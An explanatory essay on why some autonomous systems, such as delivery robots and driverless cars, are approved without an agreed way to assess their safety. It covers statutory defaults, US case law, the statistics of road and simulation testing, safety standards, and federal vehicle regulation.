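# Why some autonomous systems are approved without an agreed way to assess them

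## Approval without an agreed test: the problem and its legal background

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses and carries out actions in its task without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, pilotless aircraft and software that reads medical scans on its own. Cars that steer themselves also count, although a driver supervises them. Because these systems can injure people, governments regulate them, often through an agency that can allow or refuse their sale or use. To decide well, the agency needs an agreed assessment method, meaning a procedure that regulators and engineers both accept as showing whether a system of that kind is safe enough, but no such method exists for many autonomous systems.

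In July 2018 the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a research programme at the University of York in England, published a paper on the obstacles to regulating robots and other autonomous systems. Agencies have to make decisions about these systems before the obstacles are resolved. According to the paper's web version, *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, regulators keep some systems out because the solutions are missing. They approve others, although there is "no agreed way of assessing the systems", because the regulatory framework holds "no grounds for rejecting them". The web version names no regulator and gives no number of cases, so this is a hypothesis about how regulation works that only evidence from particular decisions can confirm.

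The programme calls these obstacles critical barriers. A critical barrier is a problem that someone must solve, for a particular system or domain, to avoid at least one of five risks. The first is that a safe system stays out of use and the public loses its benefit. The second is that an unsafe system comes into use because there is no clear evidence about its operation. The other three are that safe technology spreads slowly, that a whole domain makes no progress in adopting it, and that accidents accumulate until there is a backlash. The first two are errors in single decisions, while the last three look more like the cumulative effects of such errors over the years. Those three can also reinforce each other, since a backlash after a few unsafe systems are approved will keep safe ones out too.

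The University of York gives fourteen example questions. One is how to ensure that a human operator who must take back control from a partly autonomous system knows enough about the situation to do so safely. Another concerns systems that keep learning in use, since evidence gathered before approval may no longer describe how they behave. A third is how to show that the examples used to train and test a learning system cover enough of the environment it will meet. These are engineering problems, but several are also legal. For example, the question about systems that keep learning in use includes what regulatory framework would allow anyone to accept the remaining risk.

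### Two ways to be wrong

A system is either safe enough or not, and the regulator either admits it or refuses it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Regulator admits it | Regulator refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe enough** | Correct: people get the benefit | Error: people lose the benefit |
| **Not safe enough** | Error: people are exposed to the danger | Correct: people avoid the danger |

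A good assessment method keeps most decisions in the two correct boxes. Without one, either error becomes likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 firms apply, that 80 of their systems are safe enough and 20 are not, and that the agency cannot tell which are which. An agency that admits whatever it cannot fault will admit all 100 and be wrong 20 times. An agency that refuses whatever it cannot vouch for will refuse all 100 and be wrong 80 times. The two staffs know equally little about the systems. All that separates them is a rule for cases in which the evidence runs out. (The counts do not settle which agency does worse, since one dangerous system might do more harm than several safe ones do good.)

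An approval without an agreed test is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The system may well be one of the 80, but nobody can show that it is, and the agency would also have approved one of the 20.

### Permissive and prohibitive defaults

The rule for what to do when nobody knows how to assess a product usually comes from the law, often from a statute written with something else in mind. In most areas of life, people may do whatever no rule forbids, so a firm that invents a new kind of umbrella can sell it. For some activities, legislatures have reversed this default by requiring a licence or approval first. The U.S. Code's section *New drugs*, for example, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. Where approval is required, a product that no legislator foresaw starts out unlawful, and its maker must make the case for allowing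 it.

US chemicals law has used both approaches under the same agency. From 1976 to 2016, a company with a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could go to market after 90 days if the agency raised no objection. The company did not have to produce new safety data first, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article on the Toxic Substances Control Act, although the EPA could make such data a condition. If a submission's only problem was too little information, the EPA "dropped" the chemical from review, according to the agency's *Day 90 Report* (2016). The company could then proceed. The pattern York describes has therefore also occurred outside robotics.

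Congress reversed the default in June 2016. Under the U.S. Code, a company may now manufacture a new chemical only after the EPA has reviewed its notice and made an affirmative determination about the chemical's safety. Insufficient information is by itself a reason for the agency to issue an order restricting the chemical. By 19 September 2016 the EPA had reached interim determinations on 199 of the cases already in its queue when the law changed. Twelve of these rested on insufficient information, and in most of the rest, staff had found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The change also delayed decisions. Of the 334 notices pending on the day the law changed, 291 still awaited a final outcome, all with the review clock stopped at the submitters' request. The law remains contested. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate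 not to weaken it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

### One delivery robot under two statutes

When a product needs approval, the law's wording also determines whether the official must, may or may not approve it. "Shall approve if" requires approval once the applicant meets the conditions. "May approve" leaves the official a choice. "May not approve unless" forbids approval until the official has made some finding, typically about safety.

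Suppose a firm wants to run a six-wheeled delivery robot on a town's pavements. The robot steers by a learned vision system and has covered 5,000 kilometres in trials, with an attendant walking behind, without hurting anyone. An official at the licensing authority wonders whether it would recognise a person lying on the ground, who looks little like the upright pedestrians in its training images. The firm could stage that scene with a dummy, but it could not show that it had thought of every other scene like it, and engineers have no accepted procedure for showing this.

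The robot, the trial record and the gap in knowledge are the same in both towns, but the statutes differ. Under the first, the authority *shall approve* a delivery robot *if* it weighs less than 50 kilograms, travels no faster than 6 kilometres an hour, and carries lights, a brake and insurance. The robot meets all five conditions, none of which concerns what it can recognise, so the official has to approve it. Under the second, the authority *may not approve* a delivery robot *unless* it is satisfied that the robot will not endanger pedestrians. The official has to withhold approval until something settles that doubt, and the firm can offer nothing that engineers would agree settles it.

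The first wording can also work against the applicant. If its drafters had been thinking of handcarts and had added "and has an attendant within reach", the robot would not qualify however safe it was, and the firm would need an exemption or a change in the law. The second wording gives officials a ground for refusal but does not guarantee one, because "satisfied" names no test. One official might be satisfied with 5,000 kilometres without an incident, while another might not be satisfied with 500,000.

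American courts take this kind of wording seriously, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA "shall approve" a state's request to take over the issuing of water pollution permits unless it determines that the state lacks the authority to meet nine listed criteria. When Arizona applied in 2002, a regional office of the Fish and Wildlife Service feared that the transfer would lead to more permits, more building and less habitat for a rare owl and a rare cactus, though the service's final opinion found no jeopardy to the species. The Endangered Species Act tells federal agencies to make sure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise such species, and an appeals court held that the EPA therefore had to weigh the danger. The Supreme Court reversed. It read the nine criteria as "a ceiling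 as well as a floor", so once Arizona met them, the EPA had no discretion to refuse. The EPA could not add a tenth criterion even for a specific concern backed by a federal statute. A licensing official's doubt about a robot would have less legal support.

Courts read the opposite wording just as literally. A US maker of a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette, generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must deny the application if it finds "a lack of a showing" that the product would be appropriate for protecting public health. Two vaping companies whose applications failed argued that the FDA had changed its mind about what evidence it wanted, and an appeals court agreed. On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside and sent the case back on a narrower point about marketing plans the FDA had not considered, according to SCOTUSblog's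 *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Law professor Erika Lietzan explains in The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) that, as a result, the FDA may work out what counts as sufficient evidence while it is deciding applications. So when a statute bans a product unless an agency permits it, the agency can refuse the product before anyone has agreed on how to assess it.

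The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* lists twenty reasons the FDA may refuse a new drug application (NDA). One is that the applicant's studies lack adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, which presupposes that such methods exist. Another, which does not depend on methods existing, is that there is insufficient information to determine whether the drug is safe. Lietzan reports in The Regulatory Review that, according to the leading casebook, no new drug applicant has ever persuaded a court to reverse a refusal. She also sees a drawback in standards that an agency develops case by case, since companies have to piece the rules together from whatever they can learn about earlier decisions. A company with a safe product but no agreed way to test it can be refused under standards the agency is still developing.

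### Why an official cannot refuse on unease alone

Suppose the official in the first town refuses anyway and writes that the robot does not seem ready. If the authority were a US federal agency, the refusal would probably not last.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act, an agency that denies an application must send prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the denial explains itself or repeats an earlier one (OpenJurist, *5 U.S.C. § 555*). The grounds must also be ones the law allows, because an agency has only the powers the legislature delegated to it, not a general power to prevent harm. Bolinder (2026) insists that a court must identify the statutory grant of authority and define its breadth before asking whether a decision was reasonable. The official in the first town fails at this step because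 the grant covers only weight, speed, lights, brakes and insurance.

A court may still set aside a refusal that is within the agency's powers if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", in the words of the same Act. The leading case on those terms is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", devices that protect occupants without any action by them. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's vehicle safety agency, estimated that the rule could save about 12,000 lives a year, and expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded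 that it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost around $1 billion. It withdrew the requirement, and insurers sued.

They won, but the Court did not order NHTSA to keep the rule. It sent the decision back because the agency had not given adequate reasons. An agency must examine the relevant data and give an explanation with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". NHTSA had dropped the whole requirement because it found a fault in detachable belts, without discussing the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on this, and five also faulted the agency's treatment of the belts. NHTSA was free to doubt surveys in which automatic belts had more than doubled usage, but it had ignored the fact that an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone detaches it.

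The part of the opinion most relevant to autonomous systems concerns decisions made under uncertainty. The carmakers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough to justify withdrawing it. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that agencies often have to act on inconclusive data, and that serious uncertainty can support a decision if the record bears it out and the agency explains it. Merely reciting the phrase is not enough. An official in the second town could therefore write a refusal with a fair chance of being upheld by stating that the trials included nobody lying down and that the firm has no argument that its test scenes cover the unusual cases, and by naming the studies that might supply one. The official would still be deciding in ignorance but, unlike one who wrote only "It does not seem ready", would have identified what is missing and tied it to the finding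 the statute requires.

*State Farm* also lists typical failings, two of which pull in opposite directions. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem. The worry about people on the ground is a forbidden factor under the first robot statute but an important aspect of the problem under the second, so an official applying the second would be at fault for leaving it out.

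Courts may not keep reviewing reasons this closely. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, points out that the Supreme Court relied on the duty to explain changes of position as recently as 2025, in the e-cigarette case. But he thinks the present justices could make a good case for cutting the duty back, since the Act's text contains little about reasons, and in 1935 the Court upheld an agency's action merely because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Pierce hopes they will not, because he expects policy would then change abruptly with every new president. Cutting the duty back would make thinly reasoned refusals and approvals easier to defend in court, but it would not let officials refuse on grounds their statute leaves out.

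Approvals fall under the same review. In *State Farm*, the Court applied the same standard to loosening a rule as to making one, rejecting the carmakers' argument for a more lenient test. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that standard in the Arizona case, where it upheld an approval that environmental groups had challenged. Approvals carry a slightly lighter burden, because the statutory duty to state grounds covers only denials. How much an approval has to explain also depends on the statute. In the second town, the official who licenses the robot must explain what satisfied the authority about pedestrian safety, which is hard to do without an accepted test. In the first town, the official needs to record only a weight, a speed, lights, a brake and an insurance policy. A court would find that record complete, although nobody has assessed whether the robot is safe.

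## Why there is no agreed way to assess an autonomous system

The most direct way to assess an autonomous system is to run it for a long time, count the accidents and compare the result with the record of whatever it replaces, which for a driverless car is human drivers. American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car several times as dangerous as a human driver could therefore get through a long test without killing anyone.

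### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small probability, F, of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of completing n of them in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence only if a dangerous car would be unlikely to produce it. Statisticians commonly set the limit at 5%, so the test must be long enough that a car with failure rate F would get through it at most one time in twenty. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

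n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. By the same formula, after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, three million miles without a death rule out only rates above one death per million miles, about 90 times the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, put the human death rate into this formula and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. The table gives their estimates for this test and for two tests in which failures occur.

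| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

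Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths, but a regulator cannot infer the death rate from them without knowing that the autonomous car's crashes are about as severe as human drivers' crashes. The rates for human drivers are uncertain too. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported.

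Fleets have grown since 2016, but a company probably won't cover hundreds of millions of miles until its cars are in regular service. An agency that must decide before then whether to approve them doesn't have that record.

### An older result from aviation

Software engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft. The target they quote most often for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this target is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

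They then calculated that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

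Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running simultaneously, the wait would be 114 years.

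They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment's data, they estimated that one program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. This achieves very high reliability if the versions fail independently, but no feasible test can establish that they do. Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason to doubt it. Some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

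A car's target is looser. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one death per 3.7 million hours, so the aircraft figure is about 270 times as strict, though the two count different events. But 3.7 million hours is still far more than a developer can expect to drive before asking for permission.

### What prior evidence can save

The 3/n rule is based only on how far a car has driven. The car's developers know more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use what they know. The assessor begins with a probability that the car is safe, based on evidence from before the road test, and revises it as the car drives more miles.

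Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reworked the RAND problem with a cautious version of this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference. Few assessors could justify prior beliefs about every possible failure rate, so the method requires only one or two that they can defend. It sets the rest in whatever way is least favourable to the car.

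Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is very slightly worse than human drivers, which a road test would have most trouble exposing. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Reaching 95% confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, so the test must slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. Engineers who begin with only 10% confidence start at odds of 1 to 9. Their test must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than the 275 million they would need if they ignored their prior evidence and used the RAND formula.

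The method can save about 200 million miles, but only by starting from 90% confidence, which the road test then raises to 95%. A regulator who accepts the result must therefore accept the initial 90% and needs to know what supports it. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means if they contain no machine learning. The developer's record on similar projects is another source, but it provides limited support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who knows only that a method has succeeded n times out of n should put its chance of succeeding again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92%. This also requires knowing that the earlier products met their targets, which nobody could measure.

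The advantage also disappears once people have died. After 43 deaths, the cautious method needs about 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while the classical calculation needs 5 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the cautious method's developers acknowledged that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence in a system after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

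### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In conventional engineering, much of the confidence in a product comes from checking it against a specification. The specification for a lift might state that the doors must stay closed while the lift is moving. Engineers can trace that requirement to particular lines of code, test whether the code meets it and sometimes prove that it does.

Aerospace America's *Scaling autonomy* explains that developers of a machine-learning model fit its behaviour to data instead of specifying every rule, which makes the behaviour harder to assure by conventional methods. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers use thousands of labelled pictures instead of a written requirement. Engineers can measure how often the model agrees with the labels on pictures it was not trained on. They cannot check whether the pictures fully define a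 pedestrian, because there is no written definition to compare them with. For example, a delivery robot trained without pictures of people lying down might still match every label in its test set.

Unclear objectives, as well as perception, make autonomous systems difficult to assess. According to *The Safety of Autonomy*, people often state these systems' objectives only partly or leave them implicit. "Drive considerately" is a reasonable instruction to a person, but it doesn't define what a system must do to pass a test.

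Bridge engineers can fill some gaps in their evidence by assuming continuity, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this does not work for software, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A system that passes one test with a pedestrian in a red coat and another with a pedestrian in a blue coat may still fail when the coat is purple.

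### Conditions that nobody can list, and software that changes

A test result also applies only to the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, hours and weather in which the system is meant to work. Developers can describe a domain in general terms, but they cannot list every situation in it. If ten features of a street scene could each take five values, there would be almost ten million combinations, and a real street has many more features, including some that nobody has thought of.

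Even a complete list of situations would not be enough, because the risk depends on how often each one comes up. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that is tested in winter and then used in summer in the same city. The same situations can arise in both seasons, but rain, darkness and glare become more or less frequent, so the winter record does not automatically apply to summer. They write that assessors tend to either reuse such evidence in full or throw it away.

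They propose instead to give evidence from different conditions partial weight. In their worked example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. This suggests that evidence loses much of its value when conditions change, even when the change is probably for the better.

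They leave software changes for future work, but developers typically update their cars throughout road testing, so the version a regulator admits may have driven very little. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing an update could require. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old, it needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test. The requirement can exceed the original test because the old version's claim relied on a strong prior belief that it had met its design target, while the new version's claim relies on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old.

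Littlewood and Strigini point out that an update made to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be. They add that some large programs reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### Simulated miles

Simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles alone were 36 times the RAND minimum.

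A simulated mile is evidence about a real one only if the simulator reproduces whatever matters for safety, such as how wet asphalt reflects headlights or how a cyclist reacts when a car hesitates. Engineers can check this by staging the same scene on a track and in the simulator and comparing the results. They have plenty of real data to compare with for everyday events, but very little for the rare events that kill people. That shortage is why they wanted a simulator, and it also makes the simulator hard to check for those events.

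Engineers use simulation even to interpret real journeys. If a car's safety monitor brakes hard and nobody is hurt, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to learn whether the monitor was right, and the answer depends on how they model the other road users. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They also describe logs that record that a monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

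Fast testing helps little when a system receives inputs often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could demonstrate aircraft-level reliability in 16 days. At that speed, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. A driverless car also makes decisions many times a second, and a person or a program has to judge whether each simulated decision was correct.

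### What researchers and regulators ask for

Recent proposals mostly aim to make the remaining uncertainty visible. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, recommends building causal models of the system and its surroundings. A model might record that low sun causes glare and that glare can hide a pedestrian. Engineers could then argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete and consistent, which would partly make up for the missing specification. But Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their environments are complex. They want developers to keep revisiting their safety arguments and to be open about how strong or weak their claims are. A regulator would get a more candid application, but would still have to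 decide how much uncertainty to accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and that engineers should concentrate on the whole system that contains the learned part. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. This is probably the most promising way to meet a strict reliability target, since no single component then has to be almost perfect. But it suits a reactor better than a car, because a reactor's backup can shut the plant down based on a temperature reading, while a car's backup may need to distinguish a person from other objects,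 and stopping in a fast lane is not always safe.

At a workshop hosted by the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024, the organisers asked six British regulatory and assurance bodies what makes autonomous inspection robots hard to assure and what evidence they would expect. The six were the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) groups their answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers cannot tell which body asked for what.

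The difficulties participants raised overlap heavily with those above. They included showing that the description of the operating domain is complete, judging how a new or changed function affects the rest of the robot, and finding suitable benchmarks and standards. Participants also worried that a supervisor with little to do might lose track of the situation, and that a company might give a robot a task beyond its original safety limits.

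The evidence they wanted was broad:

- a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) begun early in the design, with its assumptions spelled out
- systematic hazard analysis, and signs that the developer had considered more than one design
- tests in simulation and in the real world, starting in restricted areas
- proof that the safety system is independent of the AI, and that operators can step in when needed

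Participants also wanted the amount of evidence to be in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function. But the report gives no guidance on how many tests would be enough, how closely a simulator must match reality or what failure rate would be tolerable. The six bodies appear to have agreed on what a good application contains, but not on when to approve one. In a separate discussion of a railway robot, participants noted that the lack of established standards and benchmarks complicates approval.

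### What engineers already agree on

Several safety standards apply to driverless cars. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people could control it. The combined rating determines how rigorous and independent the development work must be. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driverless car can hit someone while every part works as designed, so ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI, and UL 4600 gives reviewers a structure for examining a developer's safety evidence.

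Engineers also broadly accept scenario tests, which put a car through representative or difficult situations, and audits of how a company manages risk. The Manchester participants wanted both kinds of evidence. These methods are useful because a developer who looks for hazards systematically will probably find more of them.

ISO 26262 ratings, scenario tests and audits do not measure how safe the finished car is. An ISO 26262 rating determines how much care developers must take, but nobody has established what failure rate a given amount of care produces in a learned system. (The 1985 aviation software standard set no numerical target for errors because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them.) Scenario tests produce a number, but Salako and Muhammad note that researchers are still calling for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, estimating how much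 risk remains and judging how far to trust the simulator. An audit shows that a company has a procedure for investigating near misses, but not how many occur.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

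The makers of two driverless cars could follow all these standards, pass the same scenarios and satisfy the same auditors, yet one car could go on to kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, about half the human rate, and the other 5, nearly five times the human rate. Their applications could look the same, and a regulator could not use the standards to tell the two cars apart. The regulator could use them to reject a maker who had skipped the hazard analysis, if the law made this a ground for refusal.

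## Driverless cars in the United States: no federal approval required

No US federal agency has to approve a car's driving before the car goes on the road. In many states, a company that fits an ordinary car with a computer driver can start carrying passengers without showing any official that the computer drives well. This arrangement results from a 1966 vehicle safety law, passed when every car had a human driver, and from the default that most new products need no approval before sale. Congress never chose it specifically for driverless cars.

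### Legal because no law forbade it

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, searched an international treaty, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of all 50 states for laws against automated driving, and found none that prohibited it altogether. His paper, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014), updates a 2012 working paper and starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. Many people in the early 2010s believed that driverless cars were illegal. Wikipedia stated that they were illegal on most public roads, and a *New York Times* opinion piece stated that they were illegal in all 50 states.

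The treaty is the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. No state can override this rule, because the treaty has the force of federal law. The research cars of the time probably satisfied it, since a person could stop them or take over at any point. Smith thought that a car with nobody at the wheel would probably satisfy it too, if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human. This looks like the weakest step in his argument, because it makes a car's legality depend on how safely it drives, and engineers have no agreed way to establish that. In practice, the lack of an agreed method has not held companies back, because the treaty does not require them to prove anything to an official first.

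Smith found nothing in the federal standards that generally prohibited automated vehicles, except possibly a rule about emergency flashers.

The state codes were harder to interpret because legislators wrote them for licensed human drivers. New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel but did not require them to steer with it. The District of Columbia required a driver's "full time and attention". Many codes also required "reasonable" or "prudent" driving, and nobody knew how a court would apply those words to a car whose designers had made the relevant decisions long before the journey.

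By 2013 Nevada, Florida and California had passed laws on automated vehicles. On Smith's reading, the cars were already legal and the laws mainly added requirements, though the press reported that the states had legalised them. One requirement in Nevada was that a company specially register both the vehicle and its operator. In neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, the company could run the same car without doing either.

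Smith cautions in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* that whether the cars are legal "comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion". A state that likes automated driving may well conclude that its laws already allow it, while a state that dislikes it will probably conclude the opposite. Calling the cars "probably legal" was therefore partly a prediction about how officials would read old statutes. *Understanding AV Regulation* (2022), published a decade after Smith's working paper, still described the question as unsettled and gave the same answer.

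### From the factory to the recall

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and the states have licensed drivers, usually after an eyesight check and a road test. Software that replaces the driver is part of the vehicle, so the states do not give it a road test, but the federal rules for vehicles do not cover driving.

Those rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA, the agency in the *State Farm* case, writes them under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and windscreen wipers, and how well a car protects people in a crash. None of them sets a minimum level of driving competence.

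The Act also makes such a standard hard to write, because NHTSA has to state every standard in objective terms. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court found that a crash protection standard was not objective because it did not specify the test dummy precisely enough. The court required tests to give the same result under the same conditions, and compliance to depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. An instruction to drive considerately would not meet those requirements. The lack of an agreed assessment method is therefore a legal obstacle to a federal driving standard, and without a standard the maker does not have to certify anything about how the car drives.

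An American carmaker itself certifies that a car meets every applicable standard, attaches a label saying so and starts selling it, whereas in Europe an authority must approve the design before sale. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) explains that the law forbids selling a car that does not comply. NHTSA checks compliance by buying and testing some models after they go on sale, and if it doubts a certificate, it has to find the violation itself.

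Once a driverless car is in use, federal recall law can apply to how it drives. A maker that learns of a safety defect must report it and repair the cars free of charge, even if they meet every standard. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but if the maker fights the order in court, the government must prove the defect. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, an appeals court held that this means showing a significant number of failures. The risk must also be "unreasonable". Smith pointed out in 2013 that nobody had settled whether a computer should be compared with a reasonable human driver or held to something stricter.

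| Step | Who has to show something | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | NHTSA | The standard is practicable, objective and meets a safety need |
| Putting a car on sale | The maker, by its own certificate | The car meets every applicable equipment standard |
| Challenging a certificate | NHTSA | The car breaks a standard |
| Forcing a recall | NHTSA | The car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk |
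| Exempting a car from a standard | The maker | One of four statutory grounds applies, and the exemption is in the public interest |

Companies usually recall faulty driving software without disputing the need to. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one of them drove into flood water in Texas in April 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In July, its competitor Zoox notified NHTSA of a recall because Zoox's software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). (ADS stands for automated driving system.) A recall needs no general theory of safe driving, since everyone can agree that a car should not drive into a flood. But someone has to discover the fault first, and that often happens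 while the cars are driving on public roads.

NHTSA learns about many faults from crash reports. Since 2021 a standing order has required developers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The agency can see from these reports what kinds of crashes happen. But the order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so the agency cannot use the reports alone to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

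### The same software with and without a steering wheel

Suppose two companies install identical driving software. One puts it in an ordinary car that meets every standard, and leaves the steering wheel and pedals in place although nobody will use them. That company needs no federal permission. The other builds a car without a steering wheel or pedals. It cannot certify the car, because one of the brake standards requires a pedal, so it has to apply for an exemption. The software mostly determines whether either car will hit a pedestrian, but it has no bearing on which company must apply.

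Waymo took the first route, with modified conventional cars. Amazon's Zoox took the second, with a robotaxi that has two rows of seats facing each other, a top speed of 75 miles an hour and no controls for a human driver.

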